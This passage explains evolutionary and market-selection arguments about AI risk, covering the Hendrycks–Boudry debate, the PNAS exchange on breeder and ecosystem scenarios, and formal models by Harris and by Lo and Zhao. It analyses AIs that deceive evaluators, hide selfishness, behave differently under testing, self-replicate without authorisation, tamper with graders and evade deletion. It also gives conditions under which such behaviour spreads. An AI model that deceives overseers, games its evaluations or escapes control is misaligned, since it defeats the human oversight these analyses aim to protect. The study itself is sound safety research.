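Boudry and Friederich think that who does the selecting matters most. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. Breeders have made many kinds of dog obedient and gentle, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. These dogs varied, inherited their traits and differed in fitness, yet they became the opposite of selfish in the ordinary sense. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he uses a broad definition to show that AIs undergo natural selection but bases his conclusion on what happens under blind selection. Boudry later wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls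 reproduction".

The Price equation cannot settle this dispute, because w means the same thing whether a breeder or a predator determines it. Boudry and Friederich still have a good point, because knowing who selects helps to predict the sign of the covariance, though only roughly. They acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could select AIs for lethality just as people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders also select some traits unintentionally, as the experiments on trait hitchhiking showed.

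Hendrycks answered that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines also compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They think this makes AI harder to regulate but does not make selection blind. The aviation example shows that competition need not erode safety. But plane crashes are widely reported, whereas customers may never discover that an AI has misled them, in which case they cannot select against it.

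An AI that understands how people select might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This is a fair criticism of a purely Darwinian account. However, selfishness could first arise in some other way, perhaps as an accident of training, and then spread because nobody detects it. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out catastrophes that begin with deception, but they leave aside those that involve no gradual evolution of selfishness.

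They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Over many generations, this could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that highly intelligent AIs might instead plan their own development, in which case selection would not be blind. That would not make the AIs safe for people, because the AIs would be choosing the selection criteria.

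### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. One such ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

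Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* argues that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely but probably won't last. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk or coat colour, which did not affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people or escaping. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak, because a chess program can only play chess, while an agent that writes software has skills that could help it escape.

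They also disagree about which kinds of selection count as breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests it on programming tasks. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding because people chose the tests. He says the same of models that anyone can download and modify. Their users may select for engagement or for evading filters, but medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with different aims. He adds that this variety makes AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that selection has become blind, but it doesn't show that the results will be harmless. Boudry accepts that AIs bred for engagement could do social harm, as cigarettes did.

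Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which *Reply to Boudry* answered on 2 July 2026. The reply argued that even breeding can go wrong, because developers of complex systems can test only the "phenotype", meaning what a system does, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails badly in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about a hundred failures. A failure that does not appear in testing cannot influence which version the developer keeps.

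In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely grants this but says it was true of all domestication until recently, since breeders chose animals by their appearance and behaviour and knew nothing about their genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, and *The Selfish Machine?* mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Unlike a potato, however, an AI might behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone to pursue their own goals. He thinks they reproduce patterns from human writing, and that developers respond to apparent deception by training it away. How well this works depends on how much deception developers catch. In the earlier example, suppose they discard every deceptive agent they detect, while each one they miss leaves 2.5 copies against an honest agent's 2. Deception then spreads, whatever its origin,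 if they catch fewer than one in five deceptive agents.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They do not attribute this to evolution, but think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Both sides expect feral AIs to be hard to eliminate, because any imperfect attempt would select for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand can partly evade deletion, and a clean-up removes half of these copies but 99 per cent of the others. The evasive copies then make up about 5 per cent of the survivors. If the survivors multiply and the clean-up is repeated, that share rises to about 71 per cent.

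Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and his co-authors are more worried because self-replicating systems would need resources that people also depend on, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control. Boudry objects to their general appeal to the precautionary principle because he thinks they ignore the benefits that would be lost under a ban, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

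Regulators would still have to decide which systems such rules cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They propose checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether these can change, what selects among the variants, and whether the system can access outside resources such as cloud computing. The first four checks roughly correspond to reproduction and Lewontin's conditions, so alone they would show that a system can evolve but not which traits would spread. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. These records would identify each variant's ancestors and, together with counts of copies and measurements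 of a harmful trait, would make it possible to calculate both terms of the Price equation.

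## Selection by markets and by those who allocate computing power

Economists had been debating selection in markets for more than seventy years when Cowen asked for a model of Hendrycks's argument. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot maximise profit if they cannot foresee the results of their decisions, but that markets would still show some order because firms that make losses disappear. If wages rise and no employer changes the size of its workforce, firms that already had fewer workers per machine will have lower costs than their competitors. They are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine. In the Price equation, this change comes entirely from the selection term, and the transmission term is zero.

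Alchian claimed only that survivors make a profit, not that they make the highest profit possible. They must beat their actual competitors, and some do so by luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started.

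Friedman (1953) went further, arguing that economists may assume that firms maximise returns, whatever their managers say, because firms that happen to act as if they were doing so gain resources and expand while others shrink. He thought asking managers how they make decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. But his argument depends on inheritance as well as selection. If a firm expands after one lucky decision, the industry will perform better later only if that firm keeps making good decisions.

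Winter examined the mechanism behind such claims in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), and again in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson. In their model, firms grow by reinvesting their profits, prices stay fixed and all firms have access to the same technology, so the firms that maximise profit come to dominate. However, Nelson and Winter noted that the most profitable way to run a firm may depend on market conditions. A method of training AI that needs many chips might be the most profitable while chips are cheap, but as the firms that use it grow, they could drive up the price of chips and lose their advantage. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe their own proof that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones once prices can change.

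Many firms also grow with investors' money, so their growth depends partly on which investors prosper. Suppose that two traders with equal wealth bet on a fair coin. One correctly believes that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, and the other believes it is 80 per cent. On each toss, they bet all their wealth, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to these probabilities, and the winning bets share the pot in proportion to their size. If the coin lands heads, wealth moves from the accurate trader to the mistaken one, just as probability moved to the biased coin in the example of Bayesian updating. But after one head and one tail, the accurate trader has 61 per cent of the wealth, and in the long run will have nearly all of it. The selection term for a single toss can therefore favour the less accurate belief.

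Blume and Easley explain that this result holds more generally if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, and if all traders are equally patient. Patience matters because a trader with accurate beliefs who saves too little can lose out to a mistaken one who saves more. When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs can lose out even if everyone is equally patient. Optimists may push the price of an asset so high that well-informed traders prefer to spend their money rather than save it, which shrinks their wealth. Markets for AI are surely incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on every way a model might fail. Selection by investors therefore gives little assurance that developers with an accurate view of the risks will outlast the others.

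### Changes between firms and inside them

In 2004, the economist Esben Sloth Andersen applied the Price equation to industries. The members are firms, weighted by market share, and w is the factor by which each firm grows. The selection term measures the effect of shifts in market share, and the transmission term measures changes inside firms.

Suppose two AI developers have equal market shares. One spends 10 per cent of its budget on safety and grows by a factor of 1.1, while the other spends 2 per cent and grows by a factor of 1.3. Average spending z̄, weighted by market share, is 6 per cent, and average growth w̄ is 1.2. The covariance is (1.1 × 10 + 1.3 × 2)/2 − 1.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the selection term is −0.4/1.2, or −0.33 percentage points. Average spending falls to 5.67 per cent although neither developer has changed its policy. If both also raise their spending by one percentage point,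 the transmission term is +1 and the average ends at 6.67 per cent. An increase of a third of a point each would have cancelled the effect of selection.

If the growth rates stayed the same for ten periods and neither policy changed, the average would fall to about 3.3 per cent. It could fall below 2 per cent only if a developer cut its spending or a new one that spent less than that entered the market. If developers cut corners because they fear their rivals, as Hendrycks expects, that effect would appear in the transmission term, even though competition causes it. The first developer may have grown more slowly for reasons other than its safety spending, such as a weaker product.

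Two decisions in 2026 were changes within firms. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If customers or investors moved to faster rivals because of these decisions, the selection term would include that loss. A reputation for caution could also attract customers. Nobody yet knows the size of either effect.

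Change inside a firm can itself involve selection, for example when a developer gives one model more computing power than another. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the multilevel form of the equation to firms that contain both people (h) and AI agents (a):

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w_h, z_h) + Cov(w_a, z_a) + Cov(w_h, z_a) + Cov(w_a, z_h)]

The last two terms pair people's fitness with AIs' performance, and AIs' fitness with people's performance. They follow from the Price equation if each member of the population is a person teamed with an AI, and if the team's fitness and performance are each the sum of the person's and the AI's. Harré leaves open how to measure these two terms in a real firm.

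### AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AI systems design their own successors while people still control the computing power. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and each program has a fixed probability of designing each of the successors on its branches. People cannot change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power to give to each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness w.

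Harris derives the Price equation and takes fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower mean fitness. This is a version of a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The transmission term can be negative, however, so mean fitness can still fall. For example, each program might design exactly one successor, which earns less computing power than its parent. Each generation then contains only one kind of program, so selection has no effect, and fitness can keep falling towards zero.

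Even when programs compete, the fittest one may not have the most descendants in the long run. Suppose that two lineages start at the same size. One triples in its first generation and then stops growing, while the other doubles in every generation. The first is ahead after one generation, but after five, the second has 32 members for every 3 of the first. Harris therefore measures a program's prospects by the average growth of its lineage over many generations, using the geometric mean because growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

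Average fitness can go up and down forever even if every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. To guarantee that fitness rises, he adds a condition called locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and designs only further copies of itself. When a program is fitter than its predecessors, its locked copies preserve that fitness even if its other successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach. Without this limit, a new program may be so fit that its descendants, most of them useless, vastly outnumber all the older locked copies.

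High fitness means only that a program receives a lot of computing power. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and one by deceiving the program's evaluators. For example, capability might earn up to 5 units of computing power and deception up to 2 more. Under locking, average fitness then approaches 7, which requires both capability and deception to approach their maximum contributions.

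This result assumes that programs design the two traits independently, so that being deceptive never makes a program less capable. It also depends on how people respond to deception, because Harris proves that the computing power earned through deception reaches its maximum, not that the amount of deception does. If evaluators caught most deceptive programs and withdrew their computing power, honest programs would earn the most, and the same theorem would predict honesty.

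Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. His model leaves out communication between AIs, any response by AIs to human behaviour, and the reuse of code from other lineages. The last omission matters because AI engineers often borrow features from rival systems, as Boudry and Friederich point out.

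### When helping people pays

People have full control over how AIs multiply in Harris's model, but less in Lo and Zhao's (2026) *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Here, AI systems earn resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. An aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on multiplying. The trait z is the share of a lineage's copies that are aligned. Occasionally, with probability p in each generation, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure hits every copy at once. People then help an aligned copy recover with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

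If people help both kinds equally often, so that s is one half, selection eliminates alignment, even if aligned AIs make people richer and better able to support AI. Every lineage shares that benefit, so it raises mean fitness w̄ but adds nothing to the covariance between alignment and fitness. The cost c makes that covariance negative.

Selective rewards can reverse this. Suppose people also reward copies in normal times, with a bonus worth a fraction B of what a copy normally earns. Selection favours complete alignment if (2s − 1)B is at least c. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. If alignment uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources (c = 0.1) and people are right 90 per cent of the time (s = 0.9), a bonus of 12.5 per cent is enough. When people copy the AIs that please them, as Cowen describes, the copying is a reward of this kind, provided that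 those AIs also benefit them.

Some alignment can survive even without such bonuses, as insurance. Suppose that in a normal generation a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and an aligned one 1.8, and that after a shock people restore every aligned copy and no others. A fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. Over twenty generations with one shock, a lineage that is half aligned grows by a factor of 1.9¹⁹ × 0.5, about 40 per cent more than a fully aligned one, which grows by 1.8¹⁹. In general, when people offer only restoration, selection favours an aligned share of

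z* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where a is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. A negative result means no alignment, and a result above one means complete alignment.

If shocks come every twenty generations on average and the cost is 10 per cent, the best share is 0.5 when people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot restore itself. It falls to 0.45 if people are right 95 per cent of the time, and to 0.24 if the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can. Alignment disappears if people are right less than about 74 per cent of the time. It also disappears once a lineage can restore itself a little more than half as well as people can, however accurate they are.

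The insurance effect requires the copies in a lineage to act independently. If they all did the same thing in each generation, a mixture would offer no protection, and selection would favour a lineage that was wholly aligned or wholly self-directed. Copies of the same model may well behave alike, so this assumption may not hold.

Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would keep telling the two kinds of AI apart. Evaluating AIs takes effort. If everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, careful evaluators in the model have fewer descendants than people who don't bother, and careful evaluation dies out. The model treats evaluation as a hereditary human habit. In practice, a government could fund it through taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions.

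They analyse deception in a separate version of the model, without shocks or bonuses. In this version, people punish AIs that they judge to be self-directed by reducing the number of copies those AIs leave. Compliant AIs lose 10 per cent of their growth by being aligned. AIs that only look aligned lose 15 per cent and those that multiply outside human control lose 20 per cent, but neither kind is ever punished. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the compliant and openly self-directed AIs. The table shows growth relative to an AI with no such losses or penalties.

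| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Only looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty favours open self-direction, while a stronger one favours pretence because people sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake. The upper limit depends on how often they do so. If they misjudged 5 per cent of AIs instead of 10, compliance would still do best even under a total ban on copying. As in Harris's model, deception spreads only if it brings in resources, but here it has to compete with honesty. Automated tests might not solve the problem. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or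 tampering with the system that graded them.

Alignment that depends on penalties can fade once people lose control. If full alignment lowers an AI's fitness by 5 per cent and people no longer favour aligned AIs, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after fifty generations without shocks.

Even where some alignment survives, it may not be enough to protect people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as the ratio of AIs to people rises. In one set of simulations, AIs could recover from shocks without help, but a larger human population could give them more help and so make alignment more worthwhile. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point, and in 52 per cent of them alignment reached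 the level needed for lasting human population growth within ten human generations. When few shocks came early, AIs could multiply so fast that the human population shrank before alignment had risen far enough.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", since quantities such as s and a are hard to estimate. The accuracy of human evaluation, s, may be the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can give evaluators systems whose behaviour they already know and count the mistakes. Neither Lo and Zhao nor Harris fitted a model to data on AI markets, and Harré did not estimate his equation from such data.
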